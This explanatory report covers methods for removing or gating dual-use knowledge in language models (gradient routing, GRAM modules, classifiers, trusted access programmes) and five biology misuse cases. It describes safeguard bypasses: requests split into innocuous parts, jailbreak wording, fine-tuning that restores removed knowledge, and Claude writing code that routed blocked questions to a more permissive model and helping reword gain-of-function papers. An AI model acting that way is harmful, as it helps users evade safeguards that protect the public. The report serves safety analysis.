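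The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* tested this on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the routed weights removed more of the model's knowledge of the subject than filtering out the labelled stories did. With half of them labelled, the loss on such stories rose by about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for filtering. The model also got worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

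Their test on virology was cruder and took almost no labelling effort. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology papers (by 1.69). The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then trained it on two of the hazardous papers. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original on hazardous biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. The 20 routed words accounted for little of this modest gap.

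### Confining biology to a slice of the weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version in a research programme run by Anthropic. Blocking the signal partway through the network also changes the gradients of all the weights further back. Shilov and colleagues instead compute the full gradient and then discard the part that belongs to the general weights. They divide the training text into three groups:

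- **Text labelled as the unwanted subject:** the whole model makes the prediction, but only a reserved set of weights changes.
- **Text labelled as harmless:** the reserved weights are off, so the general weights learn to work without them.
- **Text without a confident label:** training proceeds as usual, and any weight can change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. If they keep a copy from before this step, one training run produces two models, one with the knowledge and one without.

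The main experiment used a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, the researchers reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words. They compared the result with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Then they fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model did:

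| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology text used (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| Reserved weights | 350 | 92 |

The model with reserved weights therefore resisted relearning as well as the strictly filtered one, but kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science. However, an ordinary model would need about 5 per cent less computing to reach the same loss on general text. Part of the resistance may also be due to the model being slightly weaker. In the later stages, the model with reserved weights relearned at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model that was equally good on general text.

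They also measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the general weights, using a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. One model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens that carried no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens would. The leakage was

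$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067$$

or less than 1 per cent. With a filter, it would be 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although these are all tiny models, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

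### GRAM's core and modules

One reserved slice gives a developer only two versions of the model. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, gives each dual-use subject its own part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed it at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic and described it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

Each layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the activations for each token separately. GRAM keeps this block as the core and places several much smaller blocks, the auxiliary modules, beside it. The outputs are simply added together:

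$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the activations entering and leaving the block, $E_1$ is the core, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. With only the virology module on, the output is the core's contribution plus the virology module's. Setting a module's switch to 0 in every layer has the same effect as deleting the module's weights.

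During training, the type of text determines which parts run and which parts change. In the main test, the rules for virology text and general text were:

| Text | How often | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Half the time | Core and virology module | Virology module only |
| Virology | Half the time | Core and virology module | Both |
| General | 80% of the time | Core | Core |
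| General | 20% of the time | Core and one random module | Both |

The model learns from the random modules in the last row to handle general text whether or not a module is on. The "core" in this table also includes all other shared weights, such as those for attention.

Anthropic's summary of the research describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. This is a simplification, because in the main test, training still updated them on that text half the time. The developer sets the probability of these updates, which has a large effect on how well the method works.

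### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report nearly all their results as compute ratios. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model that learns from all the text, and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. They then find the point in that run at which the baseline was only as good as the model they are testing. If $L_i^{-1}(\ell)$ is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach loss $\ell$ on subject $i$, the compute ratio is

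$$\text{CR} = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L_i^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

where $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ is the baseline's final loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.40 on virology. With its virology module off, a GRAM model has a loss of 2.55, which the baseline reached at step 10,000. The compute ratio is 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5. If an attacker's fine-tuning lowers the loss to 2.48, which the baseline reached at step 14,000, the ratio rises to 0.7.

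A developer wants a ratio near 1 for general text and for subjects that are switched on, and a low ratio for subjects that are switched off. A ratio of 0.5 may still leave most of the knowledge in place, because models learn fastest at the start of training and may have learned most of what they will about a subject by the halfway point. The inverse of the ratio is roughly the slowdown that Rathi and Radford used for filtering, so 0.5 corresponds to only a twofold slowdown.

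The ratio also depends on how much the core learns from the separated topics. Roland and colleagues varied the probability of that learning in small models trained on children's stories. With the topics' modules off, the ratio on those topics was 0.69 when the core never learned from them and 0.89 when it always did. A little fine-tuning raised the 0.89 to 0.97, so the modules were hardly isolating anything. But letting the core learn from the topics also improved the model, raising its ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, so the developer has to choose between a cleaner separation and a better model.

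### Sixteen versions from one training run

A developer can turn each of four modules on or off, which gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model to serve. One version might have no dual-use modules, another only virology, and another both virology and cybersecurity. Producing all 16 versions by filtering would take 16 training runs.

Roland and colleagues report results for six of the 16 versions: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. Training never turned on more than one module at a time, so the version with all four tests whether the modules work together. It worked fairly well, with virology at 0.95, compared with 0.98 when its module was the only one on. But the ratio for general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90, so a user approved for everything would get a slightly weaker general model.

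Roland and colleagues also increased the number of modules in the story models from four to 20, one for each topic, which would allow about a million versions of the model. Topics with their modules on stayed at around 0.9, while topics with their modules off rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, partly because each topic had less text to train its module.

### The test on four dual-use subjects

The models in the main experiment had 800 million weights and were trained on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a company might want to restrict. Each module added 49 million weights.

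Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, with the unlearning method MaxEnt and with LoRA adapters. MaxEnt trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all words when it reads unwanted text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices to a model whose own weights stay fixed:

$$h_{\text{out}} = W h_{\text{in}} + B A\, h_{\text{in}}$$

The matrix $W$ is part of the original model, and the thin matrices $A$ and $B$ make up the adapter. A typical $W$ in this experiment has 6,400 rows and 1,600 columns, and its adapter has about a tenth as many numbers. Roland and colleagues trained the original model on general text only, then trained one adapter on each dual-use subject. An adapter is therefore another kind of removable part, and without it the user has an ordinary filtered model.

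These are the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues give for each method, averaged over five versions of the model:

| Method | General text | Subjects left on | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five training runs) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

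MaxEnt initially had the lowest ratio for removed subjects, but fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge, as it did with other unlearning methods. GRAM came close to filtering with a fifth as much training. GRAM also beat filtering on subjects that were left on, but that lead is less meaningful because Roland and colleagues showed the GRAM model dual-use text three or four times as often as its share of the data, to compensate for a side effect of their training set-up.

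The fine-tuning attack was small, using about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could recover part of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

The ratios behind the average for removed subjects also vary widely. With only the virology module on, the programming language Lisp had a ratio of 0.07, nuclear physics 0.65 and cybersecurity 0.76. Based on the averages, the ratio for virology is roughly 0.7 when its own module is off. GRAM therefore worked very well on Lisp but much less well on the subjects that raise safety concerns.

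Most of this weakness probably comes from the data. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets. They removed Lisp from the general code but counted all web text as general, including any pages about viruses or computer security. Filtering did no better on average because it used the same labels. Better labels might lower the ratios considerably, since Rathi and Radford's document filter for medicine produced a slowdown of about 30. The experiment so far shows that GRAM can imitate a weak filter.

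LoRA did slightly better than GRAM at removal and at resisting fine-tuning, and it is much more familiar. GRAM's clearest advantage was in combining subjects. With all four adapters on, LoRA's ratios fell to 0.76 for general text and 0.78 for virology. A developer who needed only a few fixed combinations could perhaps train an adapter for each, but that would be impractical for hundreds. Roland and colleagues note that their test favoured LoRA, because each subject had little text and small adapters may not absorb larger amounts as well.

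### When half the labels are missing

GRAM also handles unlabelled text better than filtering and LoRA. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights after removing the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM trained the core and every module on it together. With all the dual-use parts removed, the average compute ratio for the four subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

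Absorption probably explains this. Once training on labelled papers has specialised a module in virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly change that module too, so deleting it removes what the model learned from both. Cloud and colleagues found support for this by testing a design with separate blocks for wanted and unwanted stories, in which only one block ran at a time. The block for unwanted stories never ran on the unlabelled ones, so it couldn't absorb them, and removal failed unless every story had a label.

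After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, while filtering's stayed at 0.85, so more than half of the advantage disappeared. The setup of the comparison also favored GRAM. A developer with labels for half the data would normally train a classifier on them and use it to sort the rest, rather than treat it all as harmless. The missing labels were random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document, such as papers that describe a dangerous method in unusual terms. A module that has never trained on such papers may not absorb the knowledge in them.

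### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, increasing the training text in step with the model. These compute ratios are for the version with only virology on, so the removed subjects are cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp:

| Model size (weights) | Removed subjects, filtering | Removed subjects, GRAM | Removed subjects after fine-tuning, GRAM | Virology, GRAM |
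|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.51 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and removal became more effective as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more from the specialised papers and so lose more without them.

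The improvement after fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. The attack used half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of the training text on each subject for the smallest model but about 0.2 per cent for the largest. An attacker facing a larger model could use more text.

Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though the ratio falls. With a ratio of 0.42, the largest model is about as good at those subjects as an ordinary 5-billion-weight model 42 per cent of the way through its training, which is far better than a fully trained model of 50 million weights.

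The virology figure of 1.51 in the last row is an anomaly. It would mean that GRAM learned virology as well as the baseline would have with about 50% more training, while filtering scored 1.01. The cause appears to be the side effect mentioned above. To save memory when training the smaller models, Roland and colleagues added up the gradients from several batches of text before changing any weights, which mixed general text into what the modules learned. They compensated by training the models on more dual-use text. For the largest model, they fixed the mixing but did not reduce the extra text.

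A separate run with 200 million weights supports this explanation. Fixing the mixing without adding dual-use text raised the ratio for subjects left on from 0.75 to 1.11 and kept the ratio for removed subjects almost the same. Roland and colleagues believe the correct figure for the largest model would be close to the figure for filtering. They trained the 2-billion and 5-billion models only once each, so the last two rows of the table are the least certain.

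### Removal for some users and access for others

A module that is switched off isn't used to produce the answer, so no prompt can bring out the knowledge stored in it. This is the main difference from refusal training and hidden tokens, where the knowledge is always active and the model has to be trained not to use it. The same service can switch on a virology module for approved virologists and leave it off for other users, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a request is honest.

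The protection covers only what the module learned. The core keeps whatever it learned from general text and from its share of the dual-use papers, and users can still ask for it. They can also paste a paper into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. A reply to Roland and colleagues' forum post about GRAM argues that removal still helps, because the company can monitor what users paste in, and because a model needs more computing to process a large amount of virology text first than to use what it has already learned.

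The company still has to control access, but it now does so outside the model, in the software that decides which modules to run for each account. Wybitul's proposal for access controls uses gated modules in this way. A company could also delete the modules before publishing a model's weights. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the research promising for this purpose.

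Access to a module's knowledge can be partial. Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1 and found that the model's performance on that module's subject rose smoothly as the number increased, while its performance on general text stayed the same. It is unclear how a company would use a partly active virology module, since its answers might be less accurate without being any safer.

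Cloud and colleagues suggest that a company could more practically use the modules to monitor approved users. A strong response from a module indicates that the model is drawing on restricted knowledge, even if the user's request looks harmless.

### Dividing the model by source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) divides a model much more finely. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 others. Every source of training text, such as a single Wikipedia article, gets its own 100 neurons, chosen at random from the pool. Two sources share only $100 \times 100 / 8{,}000 = 1.25$ pool neurons on average, so the pool can serve millions of sources without growing.

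GRAM blocks some of the shared neurons' learning. Ghosal and colleagues instead let the shared neurons learn from every text and rely on interference. When a fact appears in only one article, updates from millions of other articles keep disturbing what the shared neurons learn about it. The article's own neurons face much less interference, so they learn the fact first, and the shared neurons then gain little from learning it too.

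They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Turning off an article's neurons removed the facts that appeared only there and left facts that other articles also contained, much like retraining without the article. In another test, they removed the Harry Potter books. The model then relearned the books about as slowly as one that had never trained on them. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed NPO unlearning within ten steps. On four general tests, the model performed about as well as an ordinary one, averaging 56.0 per cent against the ordinary model's 55.5.

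This is well suited to a publisher's request to withdraw a book. It is less suited to dangerous knowledge, which is usually spread over many papers, because the method is designed to keep any fact that other sources repeat. A developer would have to treat all the hazardous virology papers as one source, which brings back the problem of finding them. The sources are also fixed when training starts, and Ghosal and colleagues have no way to remove something that doesn't match one of them.

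### Obstacles to using removable parts

Deleting a virology module won't remove ordinary biology that is useful for making a weapon if that biology is stored in the core. Moving it into the module would weaken the model for everyone without access. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate such knowledge cleanly.

The GRAM experiments also measured only how well the models predict text, and didn't test them on WMDP questions or practical tasks. Loss usually tracks performance on such tasks, but it can't show whether a model with a ratio of 0.7 on virology could still help someone through a laboratory procedure.

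No one has tested how a GRAM model holds up in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This stage changes the weights again, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the training examples for this stage included detailed answers about viruses, the core might learn from them unless the developer routed those gradients too. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for their method.

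GRAM's ratio of 0.96 on general text is equivalent to losing about 4 per cent of the training computing, and the method makes an already complicated training process harder to run. These drawbacks may decide whether the largest companies use it. A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* expected leading developers to choose a method mainly on performance, where filtering has the advantage. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says it is "not sure it ever will be".

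## Checking users and screening requests around the model

GRAM's modules are still experimental, but AI companies already control access outside the model. They use classifiers to screen requests, and trusted access programmes to give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Wybitul's 2025 paper describes how both could work together as a single system. It is a high-level proposal without experiments, so the best test of it is what companies have since learned from using these controls.

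### From a content category to a response

Under Wybitul's framework, the system refuses grey-zone requests by default, and users can unlock a particular kind of knowledge by passing a check. The provider first has to sort sensitive topics into content categories, with help from experts in the field, and decide what users must prove to open each one. The paper's example for pathogen biology has three levels:

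| Risk | Example | What the user must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

Existing regulations are a starting point for the categories, but they mostly cover whole organisms or compounds. Work with a dangerous pathogen involves several kinds of knowledge, from purification methods to operating specialised equipment, and the experts would have to judge how often each is used for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar by covering precursors as well as the controlled compounds in its schedules.

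Wybitul relies on existing services and certificates to check users. Verifying someone's identity online costs less than $2, and the provider has to do it only once. This won't reveal what the person intends, but it deters some people and gives investigators a record to follow after an incident. For high-risk categories, the provider could ask for the certificates that governments issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

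The system then classifies the model's answers as the model writes them. A provider could train a separate model for each level of access, but it might have to maintain dozens of them. It could instead use modules like GRAM's and check the user's permissions whenever one becomes active. The most practical option is a separate classifier, which a provider can add to an existing model and update quickly. To avoid delaying answers, providers sometimes use a classifier less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference in capability.

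The system's response depends on the request's category and the classifier's confidence. If confidence is high, the system refuses the request and shows the user which verification would give access to that category. If the classification is uncertain, the model can still write an answer, but the system keeps a more detailed log and holds the answer for an extra safety review. Repeated violations can lead to tighter restrictions.

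### How much verified identity helps

Wybitul argues that verification clearly benefits people whose legitimate requests are now refused. If the provider asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse, these users can either accept the refusal or prove who they are and get an answer. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 people ask restricted virology questions, 10 of them mean harm, and verification passes 70 per cent of the legitimate users and one of the 10 who mean harm.

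| Policy | Legitimate users who get an answer | Harmful users who get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Answer everyone | 99,990 | 10 |
| Answer verified users | 69,993 | 1 |

Verification gives almost 70,000 people access, but compared with refusing everyone, it also lets one harmful user in. Wybitul accepts this and asks only that the requirements deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries". Whether they do depends on how differently the check treats the two groups:

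$$\frac{H_{\text{verified}}}{L_{\text{verified}}} = \frac{p_H}{p_L} \times \frac{H_{\text{all}}}{L_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $H$ and $L$ are the numbers of harmful and legitimate users, and $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the shares of each group that pass. In the example, $p_H / p_L$ is 0.1 / 0.7, so a verified user is about seven times less likely to mean harm than a user picked from the whole group. But if the 10 harmful users were professional virologists with genuine certificates, they would pass at the same rate as legitimate users. Seven of them would get in, and the provider would learn nothing about anyone's intentions from the check.

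The biosafety certificate in Wybitul's example is also an awkward requirement for getting that question answered. It is evidence that someone can handle pathogens responsibly in a laboratory, but a vaccine designer who works entirely on a computer may have no reason to hold one, and some countries have no equivalent. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people in that position.

The framework should also make it harder to split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Today's systems refuse the harmful request but answer the parts. Under the framework, if the parts fall into a restricted category, the attacker needs real credentials however the requests are worded. The drawback is that users would have to pass a check to get knowledge that is now freely available. Wybitul considers this drawback small in pathogen biology, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the queries in a sample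 of Claude conversations.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the argument works only when the parts are specialised. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an Iranian group that used Claude to build surveillance tools. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group divided the work into ordinary web-development tasks. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods mostly needed price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. No provider would demand a certificate for web development or price quotes, so a framework based on content categories would have let nearly all of this work through.

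Identity checks might still help in such cases by linking the accounts involved. The Iranian group used free accounts in 16 organisations, so someone reviewing a single account would have seen only a fraction of the project. If every account had required proof of identity, the group would have needed 16 identities or left an obvious link between the accounts.

### Classifiers, fallback and later review

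Anthropic's biology safeguards for Fable 5 are simpler than Wybitul's framework, with one main boundary instead of many categories. Anthropic explains that it starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is restricted and which is allowed. It produces training data from these rules, trains the classifier on it and tests the result. The company deliberately sets the boundary so that the classifier also catches requests that are very probably benign but close to the dual-use area. This safety margin was very wide when Fable 5 launched. In August 2026, the company rewrote the rules with detailed exceptions for benign uses and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests it caught by about 85 per cent. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted.

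When the classifier flags a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with this kind of fallback for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of models. Because the user still gets an answer, a false alarm does less harm than it would if the system refused, which makes a wide safety margin easier to justify.

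Fallback protects the public only if the second model is much less useful to an attacker. For biology, Fable 5 falls back to Opus 5. Yet Anthropic's threat report describes a user who, in about an hour, had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Opus 5's own biology classifier didn't block this work.

Test scores also suggest that the gap between the models can be narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the company's most capable model with Opus 5.5, from the tier below, with Opus's safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on a protein-design test and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6. The gap was wider on a cybersecurity test, where they scored 76.3 and 67.6 per cent. Protein design is only a small part of what a weapon maker would need, and the public version of Opus 5.5 has its own safeguards. But if those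 safeguards miss a request, a gap of 2.5 percentage points offers little protection.

Reviewing logged exchanges can reveal patterns that a classifier can't recognise in a single exchange. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Staff reviewed the case, noticed that a military institute would do the work, and investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The block was useful mainly because it prompted this investigation, since the application had come through only one of the platform's users.

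Such a review requires stored conversations. Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default. Many businesses want Anthropic to keep nothing, an arrangement known as zero data retention. The covert platform had used a service with this arrangement to hide its content.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the company's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, where automated monitoring checks them, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This protects a bank's secrets well but is weaker against a dishonest customer, who would be reviewing its own conduct, though Anthropic could still act on the automated findings. Until the system is ready, eligible security customers who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, so some users with unusually permissive safeguards may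 also leave the fewest records.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone but offers Mythos only through its trusted access programmes, with safeguards that allow more professional work. Fable answers elementary biology and medical questions, but requests involving life sciences research and development go to an Opus model. Fable can also look for vulnerabilities in software, but it passes requests to another model if they involve writing exploits for those vulnerabilities, carrying out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) or scanning compiled programs for flaws.

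Version 5.2, which followed in November 2026, keeps this arrangement. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, so the difference between their scores on a test measures how much the safeguards interfere. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 75.3 per cent.

This design needs only one training run, and the company can move the boundary in weeks by retraining a small classifier, as it did in August. But every Fable user is talking to a model that has the restricted knowledge, and only the safeguards keep them from getting it.

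The model's own judgement is a poor substitute for an outside check. Anthropic's safety assessment of Mythos 5.1 found that the model is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. Someone who falsely claims to be running an approved penetration test may therefore have a better chance of getting help from Mythos 5.1, the more capable model.

Governments can also restrict who uses a model. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for some US organisations only after the government approved. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations first, while it worked with the government on giving others access.

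### The trusted access programmes in late 2026

OpenAI has three access routes for biologists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application page for the most general one, and *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another for select institutions. The third gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research. According to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI is extending this third route to developers of defensive tools and to government partners.

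Anthropic has one programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, and two for computer security. Project Glasswing gives Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software. The Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October, is open to a wider range of security teams (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Programme | Who can get access | What approval opens | What stays restricted |
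|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose research purpose fits their mission | Mainline models for legitimate biology research | Anything outside the approved uses |
| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions that have a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Weaponisation and other acute risks |
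| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Vetted research organisations, biodefence developers, and selected US and allied government partners | OpenAI's most capable models for biology | Uses outside the approved mission |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards designed for professional research | Everything covered by the other safeguards |
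| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Qualifying security professionals, in three tiers | The same range of models with fewer cybersecurity blocks | Depends on the tier |
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing | Organisations securing the most critical software | Mythos models for defensive security | Not available to the general public |

OpenAI relies heavily on contracts. In the general biology programme, applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. The approved uses are broad and include vaccine development, genomics, public health and supervised teaching. For the customer's own staff, the terms list channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours,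 and OpenAI can suspend access whenever it thinks this necessary.

Such terms matter to a university or a drug company, which could lose money and reputation by breaking them. A state laboratory that intends to lie on the form has little reason to fear a breach-of-contract claim from an American company. OpenAI can ask for further documents before and after approval, and the programme's ability to keep such a laboratory out will depend on how carefully staff check them.

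The other two routes are more selective. Institutions ask their OpenAI account representative for an application to the special access programme, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Early partners for GPT-Rosalind include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. In the biodefence programme, OpenAI pays for developers' access and accepts qualified applicants from any country.

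Teams can apply for whichever of Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers suits their work. All three include the company's most capable models, so the tiers presumably differ in what the classifiers block. Under one customer's approval letter, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the system stops blocking activities such as basic penetration testing and bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The approval covers a single organisation's account, and monitoring continues.

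Project Glasswing began with a small group of partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's counterpart to Mythos 5.2, scored 61 per cent on a cybersecurity test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent, but the test used different tasks for each model.

All of these programmes control access less finely than Wybitul's framework. They mostly vet organisations, whereas Wybitul wanted to verify individual users, and they grant access to a whole field at once. A laboratory approved for vaccine research, for example, doesn't have to apply separately for each kind of knowledge about pathogens. This is easier to administer, but if a researcher goes beyond the approved project, the only safeguards are the remaining classifiers, the monitoring and the customer's own management.

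### Five biology cases

The biology section of Anthropic's threat report provides the fullest public evidence of how these checks fail. It describes five projects that the company considered potentially useful for biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Project | How the user reached Claude | What the safeguards did |
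|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate | Blocked the grant application |
| Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | A US server and an email address with a generated name | Confined the work to two weak models |
| Studying how orthopoxviruses evade immunity | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Allowed Opus 5 to draft the grant application |
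| Designing new molecules based on animal venoms | An account in an unsupported region | Allowed most of the work |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | An account in an unsupported region | Allowed most of the work |

The classifiers did well on the two projects closest to what their designers had in mind. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because stronger models blocked the subject. Anthropic estimates that these models mostly helped the researcher with clerical work and planning.

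Even the successful blocks had limits. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then had the platform send sensitive questions to another company's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented it as a fix for over-refusals. Claude later helped edit the project's research papers, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. Strict screening at one company is less useful when a competitor's model will answer the same question, and a classifier that reads text can miss a project whose description has changed.

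In the other three cases, the classifiers mostly worked as designed but still let the research through, because they were meant to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons. The orthopoxvirus project aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, and the venom project was looking for painkillers and antidepressants. But the same findings could help someone make a virus more dangerous or design a paralysing toxin. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, because the text doesn't reveal the purpose. Users also get some requests past classifiers by deliberately wording them to avoid detection, which is known as jailbreaking.

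### Expertise and good purpose

These cases give reason to be careful about trusting a trained virologist with virology more than a stranger. The orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment facilities, so the applicants may well have held the biosafety certificates that Wybitul's framework requires. Making a pathogen more dangerous takes the same training as developing a vaccine against it. In the earlier formula, $p_H / p_L$ is well below 1 for amateurs, who can't get the certificate, but may be close to 1 for professionals.

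A user's good faith doesn't guarantee that their work is harmless either. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An interviewer could have questioned such a scientist at length without finding any dishonesty.

Openly malicious requests, by contrast, tend to come from less sophisticated users. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the cases "an incredibly nuanced situation," according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

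The most informative facts in the five cases were about institutions and conduct. A military institute was to carry out what looked like a civilian chikungunya project, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports. A vetting team could ask about such facts, which a certificate wouldn't reveal. Wybitul is therefore right that real-world context helps, but the useful context includes much more than a person's name and qualifications.

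Hidden accounts are weaker evidence of bad intent than they seem, because Anthropic doesn't offer its service in the countries concerned and a scientist there has to evade the restrictions even to get help with cancer research. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Some press coverage overstates this evidence. Engadget's title calls the projects "biological weapon research", though Anthropic says only that they could support it. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, and it withheld the names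 of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. The cases show that expertise and a respectable-looking project aren't enough to establish a user's purpose, but they don't show how often experts misuse a model.

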